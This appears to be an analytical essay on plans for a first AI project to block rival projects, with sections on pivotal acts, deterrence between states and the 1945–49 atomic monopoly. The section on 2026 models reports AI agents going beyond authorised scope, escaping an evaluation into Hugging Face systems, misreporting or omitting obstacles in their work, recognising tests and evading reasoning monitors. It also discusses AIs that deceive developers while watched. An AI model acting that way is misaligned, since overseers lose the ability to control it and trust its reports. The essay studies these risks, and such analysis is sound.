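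Other critics doubt that the strawberry task measures the right thing. Later versions require the AI to copy the strawberry and then do nothing else. An AI that cared about people might fail this test, because passing would mean letting people die whom it could have saved. The test may therefore be harder to pass than anything the first project needs. One critic also guessed that a thousand people could copy the strawberry in about a hundred years of patient laboratory work, without any single great insight. If so, the task needs about 100,000 person-years of skilled labour but not necessarily a superintelligence, and many limited AIs might be able to divide the work.

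### Fifty researchers at 10,000 times normal speed

Uploading fifty researchers, the pivotal act that leaves other projects undisturbed, is a more useful task than copying fruit. If the researchers ran at 10,000 times normal speed, a three-month lead would give each of them 2,500 years to work out how to align a stronger AI.

The attraction for premise 4 is that the AI would only have to design the scanner and the software, leaving people to solve alignment and judge proposed solutions. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that works out how to scan a brain and run it accurately without simulating whole brains as trials, even though its developers have barred it from modelling human minds in any detail.

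The extra years would be useful mainly for theory. An experiment that takes one day would take 27 years of the researchers' own time, and a month-long training run would take 833 years. The project would also have to trust that the software ran the researchers faithfully, and that they still wanted the same things after several centuries together. Even if they succeeded, someone would have to use the solution before a rival caused a catastrophe.

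A more basic objection is that brain scanning and emulation would come too late. An AI that can develop them is very advanced, and by then weaker AIs may already be able to destroy the world. Christiano objects to nanotechnology for the same reason in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, his reply to Yudkowsky's essay. He expects that by the time AIs could use nanotechnology to overpower humanity, other AIs would have either killed people in more ordinary ways or transformed research.

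The first AI that can cause a catastrophe may arrive months before the first that can develop uploading. If that gap is longer than the project's lead, a rival will reach the dangerous level before the project can upload anyone. With a three-month lead and a six-month gap, rivals would have dangerous AI for three months before the project could start building scanners. Yudkowsky can answer that abilities may arrive in sudden jumps, which could shorten the gap to weeks. Christiano calls the expectation of such jumps probably wrong and clearly overconfident. If progress is as steady as Epoch AI's index suggests, the gap is a serious problem for the project.

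### Dividing the work among many systems

Christiano also doubts that a project has to choose between a harmless AI and one that can do something decisive. He expects AIs to make small contributions to research, by suggesting ideas, finding problems with them and proposing changes, well before they can double the pace of AI research. By the time they can double it, he thinks they could also greatly speed up alignment research, and the risk could fall without any single pivotal act.

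Yudkowsky argues that a developer can't let an AI fail to build nanotechnology a million times until it learns, so the AI must carry over what it learned on safer tasks. Christiano responds that he expects developers to train AIs on small tasks that give quick feedback, then combine these skills in large collaborations, with many people involved at first and fewer later. An AI in such a project might only ever predict one reaction or look for a fault in one experiment.

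He agrees that powerful AI has a good chance of irreversibly disempowering humanity, and that no current alignment plan is very likely to work without a lot of revision. He also accepts that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but he thinks they can learn something useful from earlier failures.

Drexler (2019) would divide the work further. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, he points out that AI systems are products that perform tasks and need not resemble minds with goals. One service might translate and another design circuits, each better than any person. A translation service can draw on a great deal of knowledge about the world and still only translate. Together, such services could eventually do everything people expect of a superintelligence, including developing new services, without any one system pursuing its own aims in the world.

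To design a machine this way, a project would have some services propose designs, others criticise them, and people choose among them. Drexler thinks that competing systems can check one another and that a project can readily prevent them from colluding. He also argues that optimising a system hard for a bounded task tends to confine it to that task.

He acknowledges that dividing AI into services reduces the problem of controlling a general AI but does not solve it, and he wants more research on when a collection of services might begin to behave like an agent. The services could also empower malicious people or help someone build a dangerous general AI. So even if the first project followed his advice perfectly, premise 1 could still be true.

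The industry has developed somewhat differently from what he described. By 2026 the leading companies were selling a few general models, which write code, analyse documents and work for long periods with little supervision. A developer can still use such a model as a narrow service by giving it one small job at a time and no access to anything else, but customers pay for models that can do the whole job.

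Yudkowsky tests proposals to combine AI services by asking how one would use the system to shut down all the GPUs in the world. If the combined services can't do that or something comparable, some other project will go on to build a dangerous AI. If they can, the combination is dangerous even if each service is harmless alone. Ngo told Yudkowsky that he was more hopeful because AIs would at some point do most of the alignment work. Yudkowsky replied that hopeful people usually have a particular method in mind and have missed one of the basic difficulties.

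One difficulty is that developers can correct an AI's mistakes only while the mistakes are survivable, so its good behaviour has to carry over to a level of ability at which a mistake could kill everyone. Some problems may appear only near that level. Yudkowsky's main example is an AI that behaves well to deceive its developers. He reasons that if this problem appears about as early as the average one, then about half of the problems of superintelligence appear after it.

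Christiano replies that developers don't need to make a single large jump in capability, because they can keep training an AI as it gradually becomes more capable. They can also study deception in advance by provoking it in weaker models. Yudkowsky concedes that this would help if researchers foresaw the later problems, produced them early and found solutions that kept working, but he thinks that is a lot to ask. Neither has a superintelligence to study, so both are extrapolating from the same weak systems and reaching different conclusions.

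Whether such an AI can be trusted depends largely on whether people can check its work. Christiano thinks that checking work is far easier than producing it in practically every field. Yudkowsky doubts that people could check a plan for a pivotal act.

Christiano's rule holds best when the producer is honest. Suppose one design in ten is dangerous, and reviewers reject 90 per cent of the dangerous designs and none of the safe ones. One approved design in 91 is then dangerous. But if the AI knows how the reviewers work and chooses flaws they tend to miss, they might reject only 10 per cent of its dangerous designs. One approved design in 11 would then be dangerous. Separate checking services of the kind Drexler describes would improve these odds, as long as the checkers did not share the designer's aims.

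### Whether the models of 2026 keep to their limits

No AI in 2026 could block rival projects. Infobae reports that in tests by the security firm Irregular, no model successfully attacked a fully protected target or solved any of the 15 hardest challenges. But developers have begun to measure whether a model keeps to the task and permissions its user gave it, which is a small version of the problem of limited AI.

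OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but dropped the plan at the end of September. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. It also reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and, in some tests, misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

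Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that GPT-6.1 had become better at finishing difficult tasks instead of giving up. Jain said it was difficult to make a model push through obstacles while keeping it within its permitted scope. Blocking rival projects would make this much harder, because the AI would have to overcome every obstacle set by determined opponents while still stopping at once at any limit set by its operators.

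The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, found related behaviour in GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI did release. In simulations, the model was more likely than two earlier models to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. AISI stressed that no real systems were attacked. The increase could reflect greater ability as much as less restraint, since a weaker model may attempt the same attacks and fail.

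In a real incident in July, OpenAI's agents left a cybersecurity evaluation and got into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, while trying to complete their assignment. On 20 September, a research model that OpenAI had meant to train without internet access reached a public chatbot. According to Mint, a monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. The delay did little harm in this case, but an AI in charge of machines that copy themselves could do a great deal in that time.

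OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and, as Bloomberg reports, resumed only after cutting off their internet access. On 17 November it released GPT-6.2 Astra with the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which describes the model's tests and safeguards. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the card's main findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit obstacles it knew about when reporting on its work. It showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read the reasoning it writes out before answering.

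OpenAI deserves some credit, since it found many of these faults itself, published them and held back a product. Infobae reports that OpenAI is investigating the omissions and has built a central system, Control Room, that monitors its models and can stop them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes outside alignment evaluations by AISI and by Apollo Research, as well as OpenAI's own tests of whether the model respects warnings and restrictions. Still, most of what outsiders know about these models comes from OpenAI, which sells them.

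### From these tests to a stronger AI

In most of these failures, the models seem to have been too eager to complete the task they were given, and nothing in these reports suggests a plan to seize power. A stronger model might understand better what its users want and overstep less. But an AI used to block rival projects would have to stay within its scope under far more pressure than an office assistant faces, and developers can't yet get office assistants to do so reliably.

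If a future model passed every test, the results would be hard to interpret. In *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, the blogger Scott Alexander compares training an AI to punishing a child for stealing. The child may learn "don't steal" or "don't get caught stealing", and will behave the same way under either rule while adults are watching. Yudkowsky thinks children often learn the better rule because evolution equipped them to develop it, just as some animals can grow thicker fur in the cold only because they already have genes for fur. An AI doesn't inherit this ability. Alexander suggests instead that a five-year-old gets caught so often, even when expecting not to, that never stealing becomes a fixed habit. The same could happen to an AI whose training began while it was too weak to fool anyone. Yudkowsky rejects this account of children, and nobody has shown which rule a very capable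 AI would learn.

As models get better at recognising tests, passing one becomes weaker evidence that an AI is trustworthy. Suppose a project thinks its AI is equally likely to be trustworthy or pretending, and that a trustworthy AI passes 99 per cent of the time. If a pretender usually fails to notice tests and passes only 20 per cent of the time, a pass raises the chance that the AI is trustworthy to 83 per cent. If a pretender recognises nearly every test and passes 95 per cent of the time, a pass raises that chance to only 51 per cent. Mowshowitz argues that unchanged scores on alignment tests therefore mean OpenAI is losing ground. That is plausible, but nobody has measured how much recognising a test changes these models' scores.

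Better tests would still not test the block itself. In the earlier example, someone who expected a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe without a block could accept a risk of about 8 per cent from the attempt. Thirty-six independent trials without a disaster would be enough to rule out a higher risk with 95 per cent confidence, but nobody can rehearse disabling the world's AI chips even once without the other projects noticing. The project could test its machines on a few chips in a sealed room, but it would learn little about how the AI would behave once it had the power to ignore its operators.

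Testing also uses up a developer's lead over its rivals. In 2018, Yudkowsky worried that a trustworthy AI might take two years longer to build than one built carelessly, and the leaders in 2026 are far less than two years ahead. GPT-6.2 Astra came out fifty days after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1. The median model has held first place on Epoch AI's index for about the same length of time.

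## What rival states would do first

Even if the first project's AI followed every instruction, other states might act before it did. Premise 5 is that neither rival states nor the project's own government will prevent the block, but a state that expects a foreign project to shut it out of advanced AI for good has an obvious motive to try. It can accept being shut out or attack the project while it still can, and its motive to attack first is stronger if the block is likely to work.

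Suppose the rival's leaders think that the block will succeed with probability *q* if they do nothing, and that they will then suffer a loss of *D*. An attack would stop the project with probability *a*, but with probability *w* it would start a major war, with a loss of *W*. The attack avoids an expected loss of *aqD* and adds one of *wW*, so the leaders have reason to attack if *w* is less than *aqD*/*W*. If they think that being blocked is half as bad as a major war, that the block has a 60 per cent chance of succeeding, and that an attack has a 50 per cent chance of stopping the project, they should accept a risk of war of up to 15 per cent. If they think being blocked is as bad as the war, and their other estimates are the same, the limit rises to 30 per cent. Governments don't calculate this neatly, but most published arguments about such attacks are disagreements over one of these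 quantities.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In the paper that compares AI chips with uranium, Hendrycks and colleagues also predict that states will sabotage one another's projects. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a project racing for superintelligence threatens its rivals' survival whether or not it keeps control of its AI, because it can dominate them if it does and the AI may destroy everyone if it doesn't. In their account, a rival therefore disables the project before it can finish. Every great power expects the others to do this, so none dares to try for a monopoly. Hendrycks and colleagues offer this both as a forecast and as an arrangement that states should try to make more stable.

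A rival state would start by spying on the project, then sabotage it covertly, for example by degrading a training run. Open cyberattacks would come next, followed by physical strikes on data centres and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. As MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out, starting with mild measures gives the other side a chance to back down and shows the attacker whether harsher ones are necessary. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* adds steps in between, such as hiring local criminals to cut fibre-optic cables or assassinating leading researchers. His most extreme step is a nuclear explosion high above the United States, whose electromagnetic pulse would wreck electronics across much of the country. He thinks each step is much less likely than the one before it.

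Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, explain why a project could not easily protect itself. The most advanced models need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. They also point to the laboratories' weak security and to the short chain of chip suppliers, which powerful states could block for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and effort that a project also needs to stay ahead, so one with a three-month lead could not spend a year moving its data centres underground.

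Hendrycks and Khoja argue that some familiar requirements of nuclear deterrence don't apply to MAIM, because it depends on attacking first rather than retaliating. The saboteur doesn't need weapons that would survive a first strike, and it doesn't matter whether the victim can prove who was responsible.

They also argue that states could treat a bid for superintelligence as an act of war and sabotaging it as self-defence. They write that Russia would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. A country with a weak AI programme might even prefer open war if it lost hope of disrupting the leader or stealing its models.

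The first project could try to reduce *D* by promising to block dangerous AI and nothing else. It might also accept the same limits at home once the block was in place, and share whatever its AI had already made possible. This is probably the best answer to the problem, because a state that loses only the right to build dangerous AI has much less reason to risk a war. But the promise would be hard to believe, since an AI able to disable every rival's chips could probably disable much else. Delaney considers a similar promise, in which the United States trains its AI never to help overthrow a foreign government and to stop anyone from building an AI without that rule. He doubts that anything a country says before it becomes dominant can bind it afterwards.

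### Whether rivals would see the moment to act

A rival state would have to attack before the first project could block others, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that governments may misjudge when that is. They can use satellites and spies to count data centres and chips, but a better algorithm doesn't show up in satellite images. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had cost much less to develop than its American competitors, and officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

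A government may miss a rival's dash for superintelligence, or it may mistake something innocent for one, such as a stockpile of chips for a national cloud service. If dashes are rare, most alarms will be false. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance in any quarter that the rival is making a dash, and that intelligence agencies detect 90 per cent of dashes but also raise an alarm in 5 per cent of ordinary quarters. Then only about 27 per cent of alarms are real. A government that attacked at every alarm would usually be attacking a rival that was not making a dash, but if it waited for confirmation, it might act too late.

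Each side also knows that the other faces this choice. If Washington thinks Beijing is about to attack because Beijing thinks Washington is close to superintelligence, Washington has a reason to attack first.

Replying to their critic David Abecassis, Hendrycks and Khoja say rivals could watch for a visible threshold, the point when a huge fleet of AIs is designing the next generation of AI without human researchers. They say that in most projections such a fleet would take months to years to reach superintelligence, which would leave rivals plenty of time. Abecassis thinks it could take days or weeks.

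MIRI doubts that the line would be visible. A model that is better at programming is usually also better at AI research, and a laboratory can hand its research over to AI gradually, so there may be no clear moment when it crosses the line. MIRI also considers the proposal circular. States are supposed to win the right to inspect each other's projects by threatening sabotage, but without inspections they can't tell when to carry out the threat.

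Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a threat can deter without a precise trigger. American generals have indicated that they might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Nobody knows how destructive the attack would have to be, and no rival seems willing to test the threshold. This answers the objection, but it doesn't help a government decide whether a particular alarm is real.

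If rival states can't see clearly what a project is doing, that helps the project block them only if they wait when they are unsure. They might instead attack earlier and on weaker evidence, because they know they could miss a later opportunity.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr, a researcher at the think tank RAND, gives a different reason to expect rivals to wait. Like Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, he doubts that any single advance would bring complete dominance, partly because he expects superintelligence to arrive at different times in different fields. He notes that Chinese experts mostly seem to see a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, likewise cites the idea of disarming strikes on AI projects as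 an example of the hype about military AI.

If Mazarr is right, ordinary competition in AI is less likely to start a war than Hendrycks and colleagues fear. But he allows that this could change if a single profound threshold made one side face strategic defeat. A plan to disable everyone else's AI would create such a threshold even if the AI improved gradually.

### Whether the threats are credible

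A state that sees the danger may still hold back if it expects an attack to fail or lead to something worse. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues argue that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, add that the threatened state can deter the attack. In 2018 the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike, and a missile attack on a data centre would be a greater provocation. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. These critics think *a* is small and *w* is large.

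Hiding and dispersing projects would make *a* even smaller. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a determined government could build hardened data centres underground or spread its training over many sites, and could rebuild what an attacker destroyed. MIRI notes that developers watch a model's progress closely during training and can return to an earlier saved copy if someone tampers with it. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that sabotage might not stop a rival determined to continue no matter what, but they argue that it would still slow the rival down and make it spend resources on protection. They add that if the rival ignored every warning, other states would know its intentions and could justify stronger measures.

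Delaney later estimated how likely the whole pattern is, assuming the United States leads. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China will expect American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that Chinese attacks will delay American AI by at least six months. If they do, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives about 25 per cent.

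The probability that matters for a block is higher, because the project fails if it loses its lead, whether or not its government ever backs down. Delaney's first two figures give a 42 per cent chance of a delay of at least six months, which is longer than the leads of 2026. His 70 per cent also reflects doubt about whether China will see superintelligence as a threat to its power. A Chinese government that knew of a plan to block it permanently would have little doubt of that. Raising the figure to 95 per cent makes the chance of a delay of at least six months 57 per cent. These are one person's guesses about a race for superintelligence in general, but they are too high to ignore when assessing premise 5.

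Much of the criticism of MAIM therefore helps the first project less than it seems to. MIRI objects that sabotage only delays a project, and a delay may be too weak a penalty to deter a state that hopes to dominate the world. But a delay may be all a rival needs to escape a block. If the leader is four months ahead and sabotage sets it back five, the follower arrives first.

The leader could sabotage the follower in return. MIRI describes tabletop exercises in which teams playing the United States and China routinely sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both projects but did not stop them. If sabotage slows both projects by 30 per cent, a follower that is four months of work behind needs nearly six months to do that work. The leader has longer before its rival arrives, but it gets no more work done in that time. Mutual sabotage could therefore help a block that depends on construction,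 provided the attacks did not reach the construction sites.

Some RAND researchers favour making AI programmes hard to attack. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to strike each other's AI, while the United States hides, disperses and hardens its own. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also recommend resilience over trying to win the race or slow it down. This would protect a first project run by the United States from sabotage. But if China did the same, its projects would be the most difficult kind of target for the United States to block.

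### The Manhattan Trap

Hendrycks and colleagues start from what a frightened rival would do, whereas Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions behind the case for racing are reasons not to race. Their title refers to proposals for a crash programme to build superintelligence, modelled on the Manhattan Project that built the first atomic bombs. People who want the United States to race assume that the first state to have superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers. They also assume that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival.

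If both assumptions are true, China and Russia will see an American project as a threat to their existence. They will also know that they must strike before it finishes, because the advantage it gained would by definition put it beyond their reach. They might hope that a limited attack with conventional or cyber weapons would destroy the American lead without starting a nuclear war. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which the runners-up regularly resorted to direct military conflict.

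They consider three ways a project might avoid this and reject them all. Rivals might fail to understand what superintelligence would mean, but then they would not be racing, and the United States would have no reason to race either. The project might conceal its progress, but its energy use, buildings, suppliers and researchers would probably reveal it. Or rivals might hold back because they expect to win, which would require a race so close that the leader had no time to spare for safety. A close race is also a problem for a project that plans to block later ones, because it needs a lead long enough to finish blocking them.

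Rivals can keep up with the project if they can steal its models by spying, and they have more reason to use force if they can't.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a "trust dilemma" rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In their example, each state gets 10 if both refrain from building superintelligence and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. Let *p* be the chance that the other state refrains. Refraining is then worth 10*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so a state should refrain whenever *p* is more than one in nine. Even weak evidence that the other state is refraining would therefore justify doing the same.

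The result depends on the 2 that Katzke and Futerman give to racing alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe how the same choice looks to supporters of racing, who give 4 to racing alone, 3 to mutual restraint, 2 to a mutual race and 0 to being left behind. With those numbers, a state does better by racing whatever the other does. Someone who expects a block to work belongs with the supporters of racing, because on that view winning alone would save the world, while mutual restraint might break down within a few years. Katzke and Futerman base their low figure on the dangers of the race, including war, so the underlying disagreement is about how likely those dangers are.

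In another of their examples, the United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, which it considers just as bad. A state that cares only about survival will go ahead. But if going ahead also brought an 11 per cent chance of an equally disastrous war, the total risk would be about 20 per cent either way, and any greater risk of war would make restraint the safer choice.

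A fast-moving leader could block other projects before a rival was able to stop it. The rival needs time to notice what is happening, reach a decision and attack. If that takes two months, a block completed within three weeks of the first visible sign would succeed, but one that began with nine months of building a laboratory would not. The quickest blocks rely on software, such as stealing the key that authorises AI chips to run, if such keys exist by then. Katzke and Futerman accept that a decisive advantage would probably come from very rapid progress, but reply that the same speed would leave little time to make the AI controllable. Rivals who knew that a sudden jump was possible would also have reason to act well before it happened.

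A project can't hide a large data centre, but it may be able to hide what its best model can do and what it intends to do with it. A company that sells chatbots has a good reason to own such buildings, and its competitors own similar ones, so owning them doesn't by itself reveal the plan. Keeping the plan secret depends mostly on how many people know it.

Suppose each person who knows the plan has a one-in-a-thousand chance of revealing it in any month. If 500 people knew for a year, it would almost certainly leak, but with 50 people and three months the chance falls to about 14 per cent. The Manhattan Project employed far more than 500 people, and it leaked to the Soviet Union. So the trap works best against a large, declared national project. A small group inside an ordinary company might escape it for a few months, if the block required little construction and the group could hide its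 work from the rest of the company.

Even a project with no such plan could frighten rivals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that AI may make it much easier to find missile launchers and nuclear submarines. A country that merely suspected its opponent of having found them would have to worry about losing its weapons in a first strike, and might keep them ready for immediate launch. Delaney thinks even an early superintelligence would probably fail to disable a whole arsenal, leaving perhaps dozens of warheads for retaliation. If so, the first project would risk nuclear war by appearing able to disarm a rival when it could not.

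### The American monopoly, 1945 to 1949

During its atomic monopoly, from August 1945 to August 1949, the United States was in a position similar to that of the first superintelligence project. It knew that the Soviet Union would try to build a bomb, and people inside and outside the government suggested ways to prevent this.

In June 1946 the United States proposed controlling atomic weapons by international agreement. Its delegate, Bernard Baruch, presented a plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission under which an international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic production, from the mines onwards. The authority would inspect all countries, and no great power could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted atomic weapons banned and existing bombs destroyed before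 controls began. In December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not take effect without Soviet consent.

Each side wanted the other to take the first risk. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its research while the United States still had the bomb. The Soviet plan would have required the Americans to give up the bomb before they could check that nobody else was building one. A first project that offered to share control of its AI once everybody else had stopped would be repeating Baruch's offer, and could expect a similar refusal.

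The United States could also have used force to stop other countries from getting atomic weapons. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote in 1946 that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy any untrusted country's ability to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control. President Truman never adopted such a policy and publicly rejected preventive war in 1950.

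Apart from moral objections, the United States had poor means of attacking the Soviet atomic program. It had nine bombs in mid-1946 and about fifty in mid-1948. American planners knew little about where the Soviet atomic plants were, and the Soviet army could have responded to an attack by occupying much of western Europe. The United States also seemed to have plenty of time. In the summer of 1949, the Central Intelligence Agency still thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was the middle of 1953, but the Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949.

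Stalin made the bomb an urgent priority after Hiroshima, and spies such as Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the American bomb, saved his scientists some time. Diplomacy didn't stop the Soviet programme because Stalin would not agree to stay behind, and no country attacked it. The United States again had to decide whether to use force in the early 1960s, when officials in the Kennedy and Johnson administrations considered attacking China's nuclear programme. They decided against it, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

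The United States had the atomic bomb four years before the Soviet Union, a lead many times longer than those between AI projects in 2026, and still did not block its rival. That is discouraging for a first superintelligence project that hopes to block others. More encouragingly, the Soviet Union did not attack the United States. It had no good way to reach the American plants, and it expected to catch up. This fits Katzke and Futerman's view that a state may refrain from attacking if it thinks it can still compete. A rival facing a permanent block would no longer have that reason to hold back.

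The analogy with the American nuclear monopoly fails in several places. A superintelligence might find and disable a rival's facilities without an invasion, which the United States could not do in 1946 with its few bombs. On the other hand, China and Russia have nuclear weapons now, while the Soviet Union had none when the Americans considered attacking it. A rival can also copy a stolen AI model in hours, but Stalin's scientists had to build reactors and produce plutonium even with stolen designs. And the United States could survive losing its monopoly, so a leader who shared Yudkowsky's view of the danger would have a stronger reason to use force than Truman had.

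### Programmes that other states have attacked

States have repeatedly bombed or sabotaged nuclear programmes. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, before it began operating. France did not rebuild it, and Iraq still had no bomb ten years later, so supporters of the raid call it a success.

Others think the attack made matters worse. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist who studied the Iraqi programme, argues that the reactor was poorly suited to making material for bombs, and that the attack turned an uncertain effort into a determined and secret one. According to Dan Reiter, another political scientist, the programme grew from 400 scientists to 7,000 after the attack. Iraq switched from building a visible reactor to enriching uranium at hidden sites.

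During the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had to attack Iraq's hidden nuclear programme. Its target list included two nuclear sites when the air war began, but inspectors later found more than twenty. The programme ended only after Iraq had lost the war and United Nations inspectors had spent years dismantling it. Syria, by contrast, is not known to have tried again after Israel destroyed a reactor there in 2007.

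Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, attacked Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz in 2009 and 2010. It broke centrifuges (machines that enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas) by changing their speed, while the operators' screens showed normal readings. MIRI estimates that it affected 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached, which fits the usual estimate of roughly 1,000 out of 9,000. Iran replaced the broken machines and went on enriching uranium. MIRI expects a similar weapon to be less effective against AI chips, because the chips differ between sites, have many owners, and can be protected from further damage if operators switch off the power.

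In June 2025 Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites and scientists, and the United States bombed the main sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. An early assessment by the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that the attacks had delayed Iran's programme by a few months. The Pentagon later said one to two years, and the director of the CIA said Iran would need years to rebuild key facilities. Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), thought Iran could be enriching uranium again within months. Before the attacks, the IAEA had estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for around ten bombs if enriched further. Months after the attacks, its inspectors still could not verify where that uranium was. Hendrycks and Khoja cite the American action as a parallel to MAIM. It shows that states will attack a programme they fear,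 but also that it can be hard to tell afterwards what an attack achieved.

In a 2010 statistical study, the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps looked at attacks on nuclear programmes between 1941 and 2000, including attacks that governments only considered. They found that attacks were more likely when the two countries had fought before, when the country with the programme was highly autocratic, or when the two countries' foreign policies were far apart. All three conditions relate to how threatening the programme looks to the attacker. In a second study, in 2011, they found that some attacks had slowed the programmes they hit, though the benefits were limited.

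If AI projects resemble nuclear programmes in this respect, a project that announced it intended to stop all others would look about as threatening as a project can. But the nuclear cases may be a poor guide to how a state would treat a superpower. Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with when their programmes were attacked. The United States chose not to strike the Soviet Union or China even before they had the bomb.

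Delaying one known programme is also much easier than ending all programmes. Israel knew where Osirak was, needed to destroy one building, and could strike again if Iraq rebuilt it. A first project would have to stop every serious programme, including those it had not found, and keep them stopped. If it had an 80 per cent chance of ending each of ten programmes, independently of the rest, it would have about an 11 per cent chance of ending all ten. To raise that to 80 per cent, it would need a nearly 98 per cent chance of ending each one.

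The rivals have an advantage because they only have to delay the first project until one of them catches up, and only one of their attempts has to succeed. If three states each had an independent 30 per cent chance of causing a long enough delay, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 66 per cent.

A superintelligence might find every rival site and disable them all on the same day. Nothing in the record rules this out, and supporters of a block can fairly say that bombers and computer worms are a poor model for what it could do. But rivals would attack before the superintelligence was ready to act, and they would target a few large buildings at known addresses.

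## Who would act, and what the plan does to them

Premise 5 also requires that the first project's own government allow the block. How likely that is depends on who runs the project. A company could act alone, a national government could run the project or take it over, or several states could run it together.

| Actor | Legal authority | Secrecy | Resources | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
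| Company | None over other people's property | Possible for some months if few people know | Chips and researchers, but no police or army | A board and shareholders |
| National government | Broad at home, disputed abroad | Poor, if it builds a large new site | Armed forces, spies and taxes, but few AI researchers | Elections, courts and a legislature |
| Coalition of states | Broadest, if it includes the countries that make chips | Worst, since any member can leak | Largest, but only when the members agree | Members can check one another |

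A coalition that included the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea could stop most AI chip production by lawful order. But if five governments each had an independent 80 per cent chance of agreeing before the lead ran out, the chance of all five agreeing would be only about a third. The more states a coalition includes, the less it resembles one project blocking the rest. Most of the argument has therefore been about companies and single governments.

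### A company acting alone

Breaking into a competitor's computers or destroying its chips is a crime almost everywhere. One of Yudkowsky's readers objected that unless a major government backed the team that melted the world's GPUs, the nearest authority would arrest the team as soon as it acted, confiscate its AI and use it for something else.

Yudkowsky's partial answer was that machines that could safely find and melt every GPU could probably melt other things too, so the project could threaten anyone who came to arrest it. But he admitted he did not see how a project would realistically get into that position. He did not expect any current owner of a big AI company, or any government with authority over one, to knowingly go along with a pivotal act. He found it easier to imagine Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, forming a closed team or making an emergency pact with Singapore.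 The reader doubted that Singapore could keep the AI, because larger governments would be tempted to take it and furious about the destroyed property. Yudkowsky replied that Singapore would be a less attractive target with an ally that could find and melt arbitrary objects.

This reply makes premise 4 harder to satisfy. A project that holds off its own government has to win a confrontation with police and soldiers, and then either govern or control the people who govern. Another critic concluded that any workable pivotal act would need an AI able to defeat every country's armed forces, and that making such an AI safe would be hardly easier than making a full superintelligence with good goals safe. The limited AI that was supposed to make the plan manageable would then not be enough.

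Some acts might provoke less resistance. The project could use its AI to run a persuasion campaign, or release machines that only destroyed GPUs and were very hard to eradicate. Arresting the people responsible the next day would not stop the machines. But the government could order its engineers to design chips that the machines did not recognise, and those arrested could do little to prevent it.

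The courts would probably be too slow to help. In April 1952, President Truman seized most of the American steel industry to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled eight weeks later that he had no authority to do so, and the owners got their mills back. A company might win a similar case over its AI, but the median model has held first place on Epoch AI's index for less than eight weeks.

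### Harm before anyone acts

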